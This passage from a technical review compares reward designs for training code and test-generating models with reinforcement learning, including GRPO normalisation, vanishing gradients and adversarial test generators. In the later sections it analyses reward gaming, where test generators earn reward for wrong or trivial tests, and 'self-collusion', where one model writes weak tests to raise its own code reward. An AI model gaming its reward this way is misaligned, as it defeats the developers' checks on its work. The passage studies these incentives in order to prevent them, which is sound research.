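Other experiments favour partial credit. *Beyond Binary* (2026) introduced VeRPO, which gives credit for passing some of the tests, weighted by difficulty. VeRPO raised Qwen3-4B's average score to 55.86, compared with 52.33 for GRPO. But Li and colleagues also tried giving harder test cases more weight and found no gain with the DeepSeek model, so the result seems to depend on the weighting or the training setup.

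The clearest success comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which used 742 programming puzzles in an invented language. Qwen3-4B had solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts each, and training on all-or-nothing reward made no progress. Training on pass rates helped for about 100 steps and then stalled, with fewer than 0.01% of programs fully correct. Sun and colleagues then switched a model that had warmed up on pass rates to all-or-nothing reward. It solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 steps, and then its solve rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

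Li and colleagues tried the same switch on ordinary contest problems and saw no clear advantage. This is probably because the puzzles all belong to one family, so a rare success on one teaches a method that works on the others, whereas contest problems require many unrelated algorithms. Partial credit seems most useful for reaching the first correct programs, after which all-or-nothing reward can be enough.

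Partial credit may also work better when each test case corresponds to a separate requirement. Mehta and colleagues rewarded an agent for the fraction of required checks it passed, with no reward if it broke existing behaviour. Before training, the median failed attempt on DeepSWE, a benchmark of new features for existing software, passed 86% of the target tests. In one task the agent built nearly the whole feature but put two functions in the wrong place, so it failed 16 of 137 tests. In such cases a higher pass rate does mean less work is left. The trained model improved on all six benchmarks, but Mehta and colleagues had only one training run, so they could not separate the effect of partial credit from that of the tasks.

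### How tiny differences become full-size updates

GRPO removes the scale of the rewards when it divides by their standard deviation. For example, rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) uses this example to argue against the division when rewards carry graded information.

This problem is most extreme when tests are very hard. Suppose eight wrong programs are each run on 40 test cases, and seven fail all 40 while one passes a single case. That program gets a reward of 0.025 and the others get zero. Its advantage is +2.65 and theirs is −0.38, the same as if it had passed all 40. The one pass may be luck. For example, a program that always returns an empty list will pass a test whose correct answer is an empty list.

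Most implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but it makes little difference here. *ThinkPrior* (2026), a paper on choosing training prompts, uses a constant of 0.0001, while the standard deviation in this example is about 0.0083.

In Code-A1, the system Wang and colleagues built, each program faces its own tests, so one program can also outscore another by chance because its tests were slightly easier. When most programs fail nearly every test, a difference of one or two test cases can decide which programs training reinforces.

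According to *RAGEN-2* (2026), dividing by the standard deviation makes the error in the estimated update inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. Leaving out the division means that small differences in reward produce small updates. *Part I* (2025), a study of training techniques for reasoning models, found that this made training more stable when rewards were tightly clustered. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) also reports better results without the division when rewards are noisy and close together, but little effect when they are sparse and free of noise.

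Omitting the division hurts learning on hard problems. If one program in eight is truly correct, the division rightly gives it a large advantage. In Bay and Yearick's simulation of 6,000 problems, the hardest quarter reached an average solve rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. In *GDPO* (2026), which studies training with several rewards at once, a small model learning to call software tools produced correctly formatted output 76% of the time after ordinary GRPO and never after GRPO without the division. The division therefore helps when a rare reward goes to a correct program and does harm when it goes to a program that passed a test case by luck, so it is riskier with pass-rate reward than with all-or-nothing reward.

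### Vanishing gradients as a general result

Uniform groups are partly a matter of sampling, since another eight attempts might include a success. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a related result that does not depend on which attempts the trainer happens to sample. For a single prompt, let V be the model's expected reward and STD the standard deviation of the reward over everything the model might write. Then, for rewards between −1 and 1,

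size of the gradient of V ≤ 6 · L · γ · STD^(2/3)

Here L is the output length in tokens, and γ measures how much a change in the model's parameters can shift its scores for the next token. If nearly everything the model is likely to write earns the same reward, the gradient is close to zero, even when that reward is far below the maximum. Sampling more attempts gives a better estimate of the gradient but does not make the gradient itself larger.

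The bound applies to the expected reward without GRPO's division. Bay and Yearick show the division's effect in their one-parameter model. Without the division, the expected update is proportional to p(1 − p), so at a solve rate of 2% it is about 8% of its value at 50%. With the division and very large groups, the update is proportional to the square root of p(1 − p), so at 2% it is 28% of its value at 50%. The division slows the decline, but the update still approaches zero as the solve rate does.

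Razin and colleagues tested their result on GPT-2 and T5, much older models, with seven text-generation datasets. In three of the datasets, the reward for many prompts was low and almost never varied, and reinforcement learning hardly improved it. A short period of supervised training on good answers solved the problem, but raising the learning rate or making the model's outputs more random did not. On some datasets, supervised training on 1% of the prompts was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it achieved after supervised training on all of them.

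*AMDKernelVault* uses the same order of training for code. Supervised training raised the success rate from 4.9% to 10.3%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 33.2%. If all tasks were equally hard, the formula for uniform groups implies that supervised training alone would cut the share of groups of eight attempts that give no learning signal from about 67% to 42%.

Razin and colleagues assume a fixed reward. In adversarial training, the test generator keeps changing the reward, and it can remove the variation in reward by finding a flaw in every program the code model is likely to write. The code model may then lose its gradient on a problem it was learning from a few steps earlier.

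### The comparison with generative adversarial networks

A similar failure occurs in generative adversarial networks, which train one network, the generator, to produce images and another, the discriminator, to tell them from real ones. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) showed that when the real and generated images do not overlap, a discriminator can separate them perfectly. Small changes to a generated image then do not alter its score, so the generator gets no gradient. The paper also showed that a common alternative training objective avoids the vanishing gradient but can make the updates very noisy. When rewards barely vary, dividing by their standard deviation similarly strengthens the learning signal but can amplify noise.

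An image generator adjusts its output by following the slope of the discriminator's score. A code model's tests give it no slope to follow, and it learns instead by comparing the rewards for a group of finished programs. A test generator can be very strong without harming training, as long as the programs in a group still earn different rewards.

A perfect test generator also differs from a perfect discriminator in what it rejects. The discriminator rejects every generated image as long as any detectable difference from real ones remains, however small. A perfect test generator that writes only valid tests passes every correct program and rejects every wrong one, which is the reward a developer would choose for any problem the model can sometimes solve. Developers often weaken a discriminator to keep an image generator learning, but weakening a test generator lets more wrong programs pass.

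### Learning from uniform groups

Some training systems discard groups in which every program gets the same reward and sample replacements, while others try to learn from them. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) gives every correct program an advantage of +1 and every wrong one −1, regardless of how the rest of the group did. If all eight programs in a group fail, training makes all eight less likely. The paper proves that, averaged over many such groups, this increases the chance of at least one success, provided the solve rate starts above zero.

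The proof is about an average, but in any one group the update pushes the model away from eight particular programs without pushing it towards a better one, and it penalises near-misses as heavily as broken code. Faulty tests make this worse. When a wrong expected output makes a whole group fail, GRPO gives every program zero advantage and so penalises none of them, whereas a fixed standard makes even the correct ones less likely. When a whole group passes weak tests, the fixed standard gives every near-miss in it +1.

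*EP-GRPO* (2026) describes another approach, RL-ZVP, which calculates advantages from the model's uncertainty about each token when every attempt in a group receives the same reward. This produces an update when the rewards alone would not, but uncertainty about a token does not show whether the resulting program is correct.

A correct example supplies the missing information. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) adds supervised training on a stronger model's correct solutions for prompts where every attempt failed. Adversarial systems that check tests against a reference solution already have a correct program for each problem. The small-step experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that adding a version of that program to a failed group could point the update in the right direction, but they used this only as a measurement and did not train a model that way.

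## Rewards that pay the test generator for correct and difficult tests

Rewarding the test generator only for making programs fail produces tests with wrong expected outputs, because such tests fail every correct program. If the reward is only for valid tests, the generator copies the examples in the problem statement. UTRL, ATGen, Code-A1 and CURE therefore reward both correctness and difficulty, but they combine the two in different ways, and the combination determines which bad tests still earn a reward.

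### UTRL counts the programs that a suite catches

In UTRL the test generator writes a whole suite from the problem description, and the code model writes eight programs for the same problem. The system drops every test case that the reference solution fails. A program then counts as caught if it fails at least one of the remaining cases. Lee and colleagues call the share of caught programs the discrimination reward:

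R_disc = (1 / M) · Σ [1 − Π Pass(C, T)]

M is the number of programs, the sum is over the programs C, and the product is over the valid test cases T. Pass(C, T) is 1 if the program passes the case and 0 if it fails, so the bracket equals 1 if the suite catches the program and 0 otherwise. The paper prints 1 − Pass(C, T) inside the product, but that formula would count the programs that pass at least one valid case, so trivial suites would get full marks. The version above fits the paper's prose and its worked example, in which a suite catches four of six programs and scores 0.667.

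A validity reward covers correctness:

R_valid = (number of valid test cases) / max(N, τ)

N is the number of cases in the suite, and τ is a minimum that Lee and colleagues set at 12. If the denominator were N alone, a single trivial test would score full marks. When they tried that version, the model ended up writing two or three basic cases taken from the problem statement. With τ at 12, a single valid case scores only 1/12.

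The total is a weighted sum, with λ at 0.85:

R = λ · R_disc + (1 − λ) · R_valid

Catching one more of the eight programs adds 0.85 / 8, or about 0.106, to the reward. One more valid test case adds at most 0.15 / 12, or 0.0125, so catching a program adds more than eight times as much.

Because the denominator is never less than 12, adding a test case with a wrong answer to a suite of fewer than 12 cases doesn't lower the score. Nine valid cases score 0.75 with or without three wrong ones. In such a suite, the test generator therefore has no incentive to leave out tests whose answers may be wrong. This may be one reason why wrong cases persist in UTRL's suites, although Lee and colleagues report that they make up less than 35% of cases with the validity reward and more than 50% without it.

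### ATGen rewards an attack only if the answer is right

ATGen's test generator writes one test at a time, aimed at one buggy program. Its reward has three parts:

R = w_acc · R_acc + w_attack · R_attack + w_format · R_format

R_acc rewards a test whose expected output matches the reference solution's output. R_attack rewards a test that makes the buggy program crash or give a different output, but only if the test's expected output is correct. R_format rewards a response in the format the prompt specifies. The three rewards have equal weight.

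The condition on R_attack stops the test generator from earning that reward with a wrong answer, but the other two parts still conflict. Inputs that break programs tend to be unusual, and the correct output for an unusual input is harder to work out. Li and colleagues measured this by training the test generator with three versions of the reward, without ATGen's adversarial loop. They recorded how often the expected output was correct, how often the test was correct and also broke the program, and how often the input would have broken the program if the reference solution had supplied the output.

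| Reward during training | Correct output | Input breaks the program | Correct and breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct output, plus any input that breaks the program | 44.67% | 62.56% | 30.07% |
| Only correct tests that break the program | 67.72% | 47.53% | 29.74% |
| All components combined | 65.64% | 47.09% | 30.29% |

The rewards shift the model between safe and dangerous inputs, but the share of usable tests stays at about 30%. Li and colleagues conclude that adjusting the reward changes the model's emphasis without making it better at the task, so they argue for training against increasingly difficult programs.

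Their conclusion holds for a system that throws wrong tests away. If the system can correct the outputs instead, the relevant figures are in the middle column, where the choice of reward makes a difference of 15 percentage points.

### Code-A1 corrects wrong answers and measures difficulty afterwards

Code-A1 does correct the outputs. Wang and colleagues, who built it, fixed the size of its suites at five cases so that the test generator could not settle on a single safe test or write dozens in the hope that one would succeed. The reward is

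R_T = α · R_val + (1 − α) · R_adv

R_val is the share of the cases that run, do not repeat another case and have the correct expected output. R_adv measures difficulty, and α is 0.5. If the system has no earlier failed tests for the problem, R_adv is simply 1 − Pass_new, where Pass_new is the program's pass rate on the new suite. Once it has some, the formula becomes

R_adv = (Pass_hist − Pass_new + 1) / 2

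Pass_hist is the same program's pass rate on those earlier tests. A program that passes 60% of the earlier tests and 40% of the new ones gives an R_adv of 0.6. If the two pass rates are swapped, R_adv is 0.4.

Under GRPO, this comparison only reduces the weight of difficulty relative to validity, although Wang and colleagues present it as a way to reward tests that are harder than the old ones. Pass_hist is the same for every suite in a group, so it cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. The division by two still has an effect, because it halves the reward for lowering the pass rate and leaves the reward for validity unchanged. With α at 0.5, validity therefore has twice the weight of difficulty for problems with stored tests, while the two have equal weight for problems without them.

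Code-A1 corrects the outputs before measuring difficulty, so a suite with five wrong outputs loses only R_val and can still earn the full R_adv if its inputs are hard.

### What each reward pays for good and bad tests

The table compares the three rewards on four kinds of test. It assumes a suite of 12 cases for UTRL, a single test for ATGen, and five cases with no stored tests for Code-A1. It also assumes that a program that fails a suite fails every case in it. The ATGen figures leave out the format reward and give the other two parts half the weight each. ATGen and Code-A1 calculate the reward from one program at a time, so their figures are averages over the programs.

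| Tests | UTRL | ATGen | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, and every program passes | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Valid, and half the programs fail | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Valid, and every program fails | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Every expected output wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.50 |

UTRL, ATGen and Code-A1 all give trivial tests a much lower reward than difficult ones. UTRL and ATGen give no reward for wrong answers, but in Code-A1 a suite with five wrong answers and very hard inputs earns as much as a correct but trivial suite.

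These three systems always give the highest reward to valid tests that every program fails, and such tests can leave the code model without a learning signal. None of the formulas lowers the reward when tests become too hard. A reward based on the code model's solve rate could do so directly, but none of the three systems uses one.

How much harm this does depends on whether the suite keeps some easy cases. UTRL counts a program as caught after one failure, so a suite with eleven easy cases and one case that every program fails earns the full reward of 1.00. UTRL rewards its code model by pass rate, so the model can still earn partial credit on the easy cases. In Code-A1, four easy cases and one hard case earn 0.60, while five hard cases earn 1.00. Code-A1's reward therefore encourages the test generator to drop easy cases, while UTRL's neither rewards nor penalizes keeping them.

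Requiring the test generator to predict the correct output indirectly limits how difficult its tests get. When an input is too complicated for the generator to work through, it usually predicts the wrong output, and UTRL and ATGen then give the test no reward for difficulty. But a simple input can still make every program fail. Most people know what a sorting function should return for an empty list, but a weak model's code may crash on that input every time.

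In practice, overly weak tests seem to have been the bigger problem. After UTRL's code model had trained against the first version of the test generator, the generator's tests caught 37.5% of the code model's programs on the evaluation problems, and further training raised that to 44.7%. The trained code model solves only about 15% of those problems, so nearly half of its wrong programs still passed the tests. In Code-A1, the code model's reward stayed close to that of a model trained on human-written tests, which would not have happened if most programs had failed every test. But the catch rate and the reward are both averages, and could hide a minority of problems on which every program failed.

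### CURE derives its reward from choosing between programs

The CURE team, Wang and colleagues, started from the task that Xu and colleagues also analyse, picking the candidate program that passes the most generated tests. They asked how often a correct program will beat a wrong one. The answer depends on three probabilities:

- p_u is the chance that a generated test has the correct expected output.
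- p_01 is the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test.
- p_00 is the chance that a wrong program passes a wrong test.

The first digit shows whether the program is correct and the second whether the test is, with 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. A correct program passes every correct test and fails every wrong one.

On any one test, the correct program gains a point on its rival if the test is correct and the wrong program fails it. That happens with probability p_u(1 − p_01). It loses a point if the test is wrong and the wrong program passes it, with probability (1 − p_u)p_00. In all other cases the two programs tie. The average gain per test is therefore

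μ = p_u(1 − p_01) − (1 − p_u)p_00

Wang and colleagues prove that if μ is positive, the correct program wins with a probability of at least

1 − exp(−μ²m / 8)

after m independent tests. More tests bring this probability closer to 1. If μ is negative, more tests make the wrong program more likely to win.

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent, bounded quantities is likely to stray from its average. Applying the inequality more tightly would replace the theorem's constant of 8 with 2, the constant in Xu and colleagues' bound for choosing among N programs. CURE's μ is less pessimistic than their measure because it counts a wrong test only if the wrong program passes it, whereas they count every wrong test as a loss for the correct program. Both results assume independent tests, which is optimistic because a model may make the same mistake in many tests.

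μ can turn negative on problems with a yes-or-no answer. Suppose a wrong program answers 30% of inputs incorrectly. It passes 70% of correct tests and 30% of wrong tests, since a wrong test expects the opposite of the correct answer. Then μ is 0.3p_u − 0.3(1 − p_u), or 0.3(2p_u − 1), which is positive only if more than half of the tests are correct. When the answer is a long list of numbers, a wrong program will seldom produce the same incorrect list that a wrong test expects, so p_00 is close to zero and even a test generator with low accuracy can be useful.

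To get a reward for a single test, Wang and colleagues estimate these probabilities from the programs the model has just written. A program counts as correct if it passes all of the dataset's own tests. The reward is

R = V · W − P

W is the number of wrong programs, and P is the number of those that pass the generated test. V is 1 if every correct program passes the test and 0 if any fails. The paper prints V as a product over all the programs, which would make V zero whenever one program was wrong, but its explanation applies the product to the correct programs only.

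Suppose four of 16 programs are correct. If all four pass a test and five of the 12 wrong programs also pass, CURE gives a reward of 12 − 5, or +7. If one of the correct programs fails the test and three wrong programs pass, the reward is −3. A trivial test that every program passes scores 0, and so does a test whose expected answer is so wrong that every program fails. CURE therefore does not always rank incorrect tests below trivial ones.

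When none of the 16 programs is correct, there is no correct program to check a test against. V is then 1 for every test, and a test that all the programs fail earns the maximum of 16, whether its answer is right or wrong. The formula therefore rewards CURE's test generator for errors on the hardest problems. The code model's reward is unaffected because it comes only from the dataset's tests.

A valid test can never be too hard when it is used to choose between finished programs. It can be too hard only in training, when every sampled program may be wrong, and CURE's theory does not cover that case.

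### Rewarding only correctness or only difficulty

Three of the teams tested the reward with one side missing. Lee and colleagues trained UTRL's test generator for 50 steps with λ at 0, 0.85 and 1. They then used the generator's test suites to choose among 32 programs for each of 945 problems and measured how often the chosen program was fully correct. The last two columns show that share for programs written by two Qwen models.

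| λ | Valid test cases | Qwen3-4B programs | Qwen3-8B programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (validity only) | 64.3% | 12.4% | 13.1% |
| 0.85 | 57.2% | 13.7% | 13.8% |
| 1 (caught programs only) | 49.7% | 12.3% | 11.5% |

The mixed reward is best, but it beats validity alone by only about 12 problems in one column and seven in the other. Before training, the test generator's suites led to a correct choice 9.8% of the time with Qwen3-8B's programs, so most of the improvement in that column appears even when the reward ignores difficulty. The reward's denominator probably helps, since a model that must write 12 valid cases for full reward will test a wider range of inputs than one that can stop at two. A run of 50 steps may also be too short for the tests to become trivial.

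CURE's version of this experiment gave a test 1 point if all correct programs passed it and 0 otherwise. After 100 training steps with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, wrong programs passed correct tests 42.2% of the time, compared with 36.5% under the full reward. They passed wrong tests 14.7% of the time, compared with 9.1%. If 70% of the tests are correct under both rewards, μ is 0.36 with the simple reward and 0.42 with the full one. The theorem then guarantees a 95% chance of preferring the correct program after about 185 tests with the simple reward and 138 with the full one. The full reward's gain is useful, but correct tests trained with the simple reward still caught wrong programs 58% of the time.

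The effects were more dramatic in Code-A1's experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Setting α to 1, which rewards only validity, led to the trivial tests and inflated code rewards described earlier. Setting α to 0, which rewards only difficulty, made training unstable and the test generator's output much more random. The generator's combined score, which multiplies test accuracy by mutation score, ended at 3.94, compared with 7.14 when α was 0.5 and 4.35 for a generator with supervised training alone. Wang and colleagues say that without a reward for correctness, the model came across hard tests by chance and did not learn how to write them.

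Correctness therefore has to be part of the reward even if the system repairs wrong answers. The evidence that difficulty must also be part of it is less consistent. Leaving difficulty out ruined the tests in Code-A1 but only weakened them in UTRL and CURE. This may be because Code-A1 used the smallest of the three models, and a small model that struggles to predict outputs can increase its reward the most by writing tests with easy outputs. None of the teams tested this explanation.

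### Whether the test generator should predict the answer

Code-A1 has a reference solution that can supply every expected output, so the test generator could write only the inputs. Wang and colleagues tried this with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. In the table, code scores are the average share of programs that solve a benchmark's problems, and test scores come from a separate benchmark of test writing.

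| Measure | Code-A1 | Without predicted answers |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 72.69 | 70.69 |
| MBPP+ | 63.33 | 64.47 |
| BigCodeBench | 34.82 | 34.60 |
| Average of the three code benchmarks | 56.95 | 56.59 |
| Test accuracy (pass@5) | 27.05 | 11.18 |
| Mutation score (mut@5) | 26.41 | 21.72 |
| Combined test score | 7.14 | 2.43 |

The test generator's accuracy fell by more than half, to below the 16.29 that the model scored before any training. This is unsurprising because the benchmark requires an answer, which the generator never had to produce during training.

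Wang and colleagues report that the test generator moved towards difficult tests faster when it did not have to predict answers. They argue that predicting answers prevents impossible tests, which would leave the code model with nothing to learn from. This is plausible, because a model that must work out the output has an incentive to avoid inputs it cannot follow, but the code scores hardly support it. Without answer prediction, the average score fell by 0.36 points to 56.59, with a loss of two points on one benchmark and a gain of more than one on another. That average was still slightly above the 56.23 of a model trained on human-written tests. If impossible tests had left the code model with nothing to learn from, the drop should have been larger. A count of how many groups of programs failed every test would be better evidence than benchmark scores, but the comparison does not include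 one.

The result matches ATGen's table, where rewarding any input that breaks the program, whether or not the predicted output is correct, produced more such inputs and fewer correct outputs. A team with reference solutions can probably do without predicted outputs if it only wants to train a code model, but it needs them if it also wants a test generator for problems with no reference solution.

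### Reference solutions and trusted tests

Each of these rewards depends on something outside the two models to determine what is correct. In the survey *LLM-Based Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) warn that this is easy to overlook when the trained test generator needs only a problem description. Their example is PyTester, which writes tests from a description and a function signature, but whose training used a reference program to calculate the reward. They argue that calling it "code-free" would hide an important dependency. UTRL's training has the same dependency.

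| System | Reference solution | Trusted tests | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTRL | Yes | No | The solution checks expected outputs |
| ATGen | Yes | Yes | The solution checks outputs, and the tests confirm that the target programs are wrong |
| Code-A1 | Yes | No | The solution checks and corrects outputs |
| CURE | No | Yes | The tests sort programs into correct and wrong |
| ACE | No | Yes | The tests help to select programs for training |

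The teams disagree about whether solutions or good tests are easier to get. Lee and colleagues say that problems with solutions are widely available and that good tests are scarce. The CURE team considers solutions costly to collect and says that relying on them limits the scale and variety of the training data. Counts from TACO support Lee and colleagues, who found 15,249 training problems with a solution and a suitable format, whereas Xu and colleagues kept 6,318 when they also required adequate tests. Outside programming contests, problems may have neither solutions nor good tests.

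Unlike trusted tests, a reference solution can be used to check a new test. CURE treats a program as correct if it passes the dataset's tests, so it also accepts near-miss programs when those tests are weak. For example, the faulty threeSum program would count as correct, so a generated test that exposed its duplicate triplets would appear to reject a correct program. V would then be 0, and the test generator would receive zero or negative reward for finding a real bug. CURE's reward thus discourages tests that find bugs the dataset's tests miss, whereas a system with a reference solution would reward them.

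Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches by training the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with UTRL on about 4,500 problems, to match CURE's training data. When the tests were used to select from programs written by Qwen3-8B, UTRL's tests led to a fully correct program for 14.1% of the problems and CURE's for 9.7%. With programs written by Qwen3-14B, the figures were 15.9% and 12.7%. The reference solution is one of several possible causes of the difference, since UTRL also trains the model to write whole test suites, while CURE trains it to write single tests and programs.

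A test can agree with a reference solution and still be wrong. Liang and colleagues give the example of a sorting function whose requirements do not say how to order items with equal keys. A test that accepts only one order will reject correct programs. The threeSum problem has the same weakness, because its description asks for all the unique triplets without saying in which order to list them, but its tests compare the program's answer with one exact list. A correct program that lists the triplets in another order would fail, and the test generator would get credit for finding a bug that does not exist. Checking tests against several different correct solutions would expose some of these cases, but none of the four rewards requires it.

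Training without either reference solutions or trusted tests is largely untried. Wang and colleagues suggest that a future version of Code-A1 could use the answer that several sampled programs agree on as the expected output. That should work on problems the code model usually solves. On harder problems, nearly correct programs may outnumber the correct ones and give the same wrong answer. For example, if most of the sampled threeSum programs leave out the step that skips duplicates, the majority answer for [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1] will contain the duplicate, and the correct program will fail the test.

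*ACE* generates test inputs without expected outputs and records only whether each program finishes normally or fails by crashing or running too long. Training favours inputs on which some programs finish and others fail, and disfavours inputs on which every program finishes. The system discards inputs on which every program fails, since they probably violate the problem's rules. ACE is the only one of these designs that does not reward a test merely because every program fails it. However, it cannot detect a program that finishes normally but gives a wrong answer. The faulty threeSum program never crashes, so no input could expose it. ACE still uses the dataset's tests to decide which programs to train on, and its score for a program combines the pass rate on those tests with the share of generated inputs on which the program finishes normally.

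CURE offers a way to train a test generator with trusted tests and then do without them. Wang and colleagues used tests from a trained 4-billion-parameter CURE model as the reward for training a separate 14-billion-parameter model. After 150 steps, the larger model had improved about as much as it did with the dataset's own tests. This second round used no reference solutions or trusted tests, so nothing filtered wrong tests out of the reward. However, the test generator had already learned from trusted tests, and it stayed fixed while the larger model trained. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether two models that keep training against each other could stay accurate without any outside check.

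## One model or two, and whether the test generator sees the code

UTRL and Code-A1 train separate models to write programs and tests, while CURE and TCS train one model to do both. A single model needs less memory, and skill at one task may carry over to the other. But if the model's own tests set the reward for its programs, it can raise that reward by writing weak tests. Code-A1 calls this self-collusion and gives it as the main reason for using two models.

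### How weak tests can raise a single model's total reward

Suppose a faulty program passes two of the five test cases in a hard suite and all five in an easy one, and that every case is valid. Under Code-A1's rewards, with no stored tests, the program earns its pass rate. The suite earns 0.5 for validity plus half the share of cases that the program fails. Adding the program's reward to the suite's gives

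hard suite: 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2

easy suite: 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5

Switching to the easy suite raises the code reward by 0.6 and lowers the test reward by 0.3. With two models, the test generator receives only the test reward, so it has no incentive to switch. A single model receives both rewards, so switching raises its total by 0.3. This happens only because difficulty counts for half of the test reward. If the test reward were the full share of failed cases, with nothing for validity, the total would be 1.0 with either suite.

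However, GRPO compares suites and programs separately, so it does not add the two rewards. The program's tokens get the extra 0.6, and the easy suite's tokens get only the loss of 0.3. The update should therefore still favour hard tests, even when the same weights produce both suites and programs. This is an inference from how GRPO assigns credit, and it suggests that the danger is smaller than the sum of the rewards implies.

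Collusion could still arise if a system gave one combined reward to an answer containing both the program and its tests. It could also arise through the program's text if the test generator reads it. For example, a comment that the input is never empty might lead the generator to write easier tests, and training would then reinforce the program that contained the comment. This could also happen with two models.

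### What Code-A1's experiments compare

Code-A1's two models start from the same checkpoint. The test generator's prompt contains the program, labeled "Buggy Code" whether or not it has a bug, and an instruction to produce inputs that exploit gaps in the program's logic.

For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained a single model on both tasks but hid the program from it when it wrote tests. They also ran the two-model system with the program hidden. The table gives the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The test score is test accuracy multiplied by mutation score.

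| Setup | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | BigCodeBench | Code average | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two models, program visible | 72.69 | 63.33 | 34.82 | 56.95 | 7.14 |
| Two models, program hidden | 68.66 | 62.99 | 33.34 | 55.00 | 5.59 |
| One model, program hidden | 70.64 | 63.54 | 33.47 | 55.88 | 6.76 |
| One model, program visible | not tested | | | | |

Hiding the program from the test generator lowered the two-model system's score by four points on HumanEval+, or about seven of the benchmark's 164 problems, and by almost two points on average. The system then scored below the single-model baseline on both the code average and the test score. Code-A1's advantage over the baseline therefore seems to come from letting the test generator read the program rather than from using two models alone.

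The differences are small, and the paper gives one result per setup without reporting how much results vary between training runs. HumanEval+ accounts for more than two thirds of the drop in the average, while the MBPP+ score hardly changed. The setups also generate different numbers of tests. The single model writes eight suites per problem, and every program is run on all of them, whereas Code-A1 writes eight suites per program, or 64 per problem. Both setups run each program on 40 test cases.

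This may also explain why two models did worse than one when the test generator couldn't see the program in either setup. If the two-model version otherwise kept Code-A1's procedure, each program still had its own test suites, but those suites weren't designed for that program. Some programs would then have faced harder tests than others by chance, whereas the single model's programs all faced the same tests.

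Wang and colleagues expect collusion when a single model can read the program, but they never trained a model in that setup, so they have argued for this risk but not measured it. The work they cite in support, by Denison and colleagues in 2024, concerns reward tampering by language models more generally.

The single-model baseline provides some evidence against collusion, because its tests did not become trivial. Its mutation score rose during training at all three model sizes and ended above Code-A1's each time. With 7 billion parameters, it reached 55.57%, compared with 53.14% for Code-A1, although fewer of its tests were correct. The calculation above applies whether or not the model sees the program, because it can write easy tests from the problem description alone. But the missing experiment still matters, because seeing the program would make collusion easier by letting the model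 choose inputs that this particular program handles correctly.

### Grading programs only on trusted tests

CURE and TCS avoid the incentive without a second model because they grade programs only on the dataset's tests. The test generator in TCS reads the program it is trying to break, as in Code-A1, and Xu and colleagues found that training made its tests more useful for choosing between programs, so white-box testing does not require separate models. But because neither method uses the generated tests to grade programs, a near-miss program that passes the dataset's tests earns full reward even if the test generator has found its bug.

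Xu and colleagues also compared joint training with training on one task alone, using a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The first column gives the percentage of TACO problems that the model solved with a single program. The second gives the percentage it solved when it wrote 16 programs per problem and one test for each program, and the system chose the program that passed the most tests.

| Reinforcement learning on | Single program | Chosen with the model's own tests |
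|---|---|---|
| Neither task | 5.63 | 5.78 |
| Programs only | 11.16 | 11.92 |
| Tests only | 7.85 | 15.35 |
| Both | 12.31 | 20.52 |

Rewarding the model only for writing tests also made it slightly better at writing programs. The jointly trained model beat the one trained only on programs, although both trained for 450 steps and the joint model spent part of each step on tests. This is some evidence that skills transfer through shared weights. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, a 2026 paper in which one model writes and solves optimization problems, calls such transfer a key advantage of the method. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) keeps the problem writer and the solver separate and does not test shared weights.

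The TCS comparison does not establish that one model is better than two that train against each other. When Xu and colleagues used the tests-only model to choose among the joint model's programs, the score was 18.79, compared with 20.52 for the joint model's own tests. But the tests-only model had trained on its own programs, which were weaker. A separate test generator trained against the joint model's programs might have matched the 20.52.

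### Grading programs on the model's own tests

The single-model approach is harder to make work when no reference solution or trusted test is available to check the model's output. Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Learning to Solve and Verify*. Their method, Sol-Ver, has one 8-billion-parameter Llama model write several programs and a set of tests for each problem. If a program passes all the tests, Sol-Ver treats both as correct and trains the model on them. It then trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, using programs that fail the tests as the worse ones.

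Over three rounds the tests became stricter, even though this procedure could easily favour weak tests, which a program is more likely to pass. The share of known wrong programs that passed the tests fell from 12.75% to 9.60% on MBPP and from 20.76% to 18.63% on LiveCodeBench. The share of problems the model solved rose from 38.60% to 41.00% on MBPP and from 18.23% to 27.24% on LiveCodeBench.

Several features of Sol-Ver discourage trivial tests. It selects test cases that together exercise as many of the program's branches as possible and that have varied outputs, since a program that always returns True would pass a suite whose answers are all True. When it trains on pairs of tests, both have the same input and differ only in the expected output, so the model doesn't learn to prefer easier inputs at that stage. Sol-Ver also trains for three rounds, far fewer than the hundreds of updates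 in a typical reinforcement learning run, which leaves less time for a weakness to grow.

Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to train a model that writes a programming problem with five test cases and then tries to solve it. The reward for the program is the fraction of test cases it passes. The reward for the problem and its tests is 1 if the program passes some of the cases but not all, and 0 otherwise. This removes the reward for trivial tests but creates an incentive to write incorrect ones. If one of the five expected outputs is wrong, a correct program passes only the other four, so the tests get the full reward. If all five are right, the same program passes them all and the tests get no reward.

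Even so, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 32.0% to 39.1% on 123 contest problems, averaged over three runs. But Chen and colleagues report the best score from the first 100 steps of each run, so the result would not show a later collapse.

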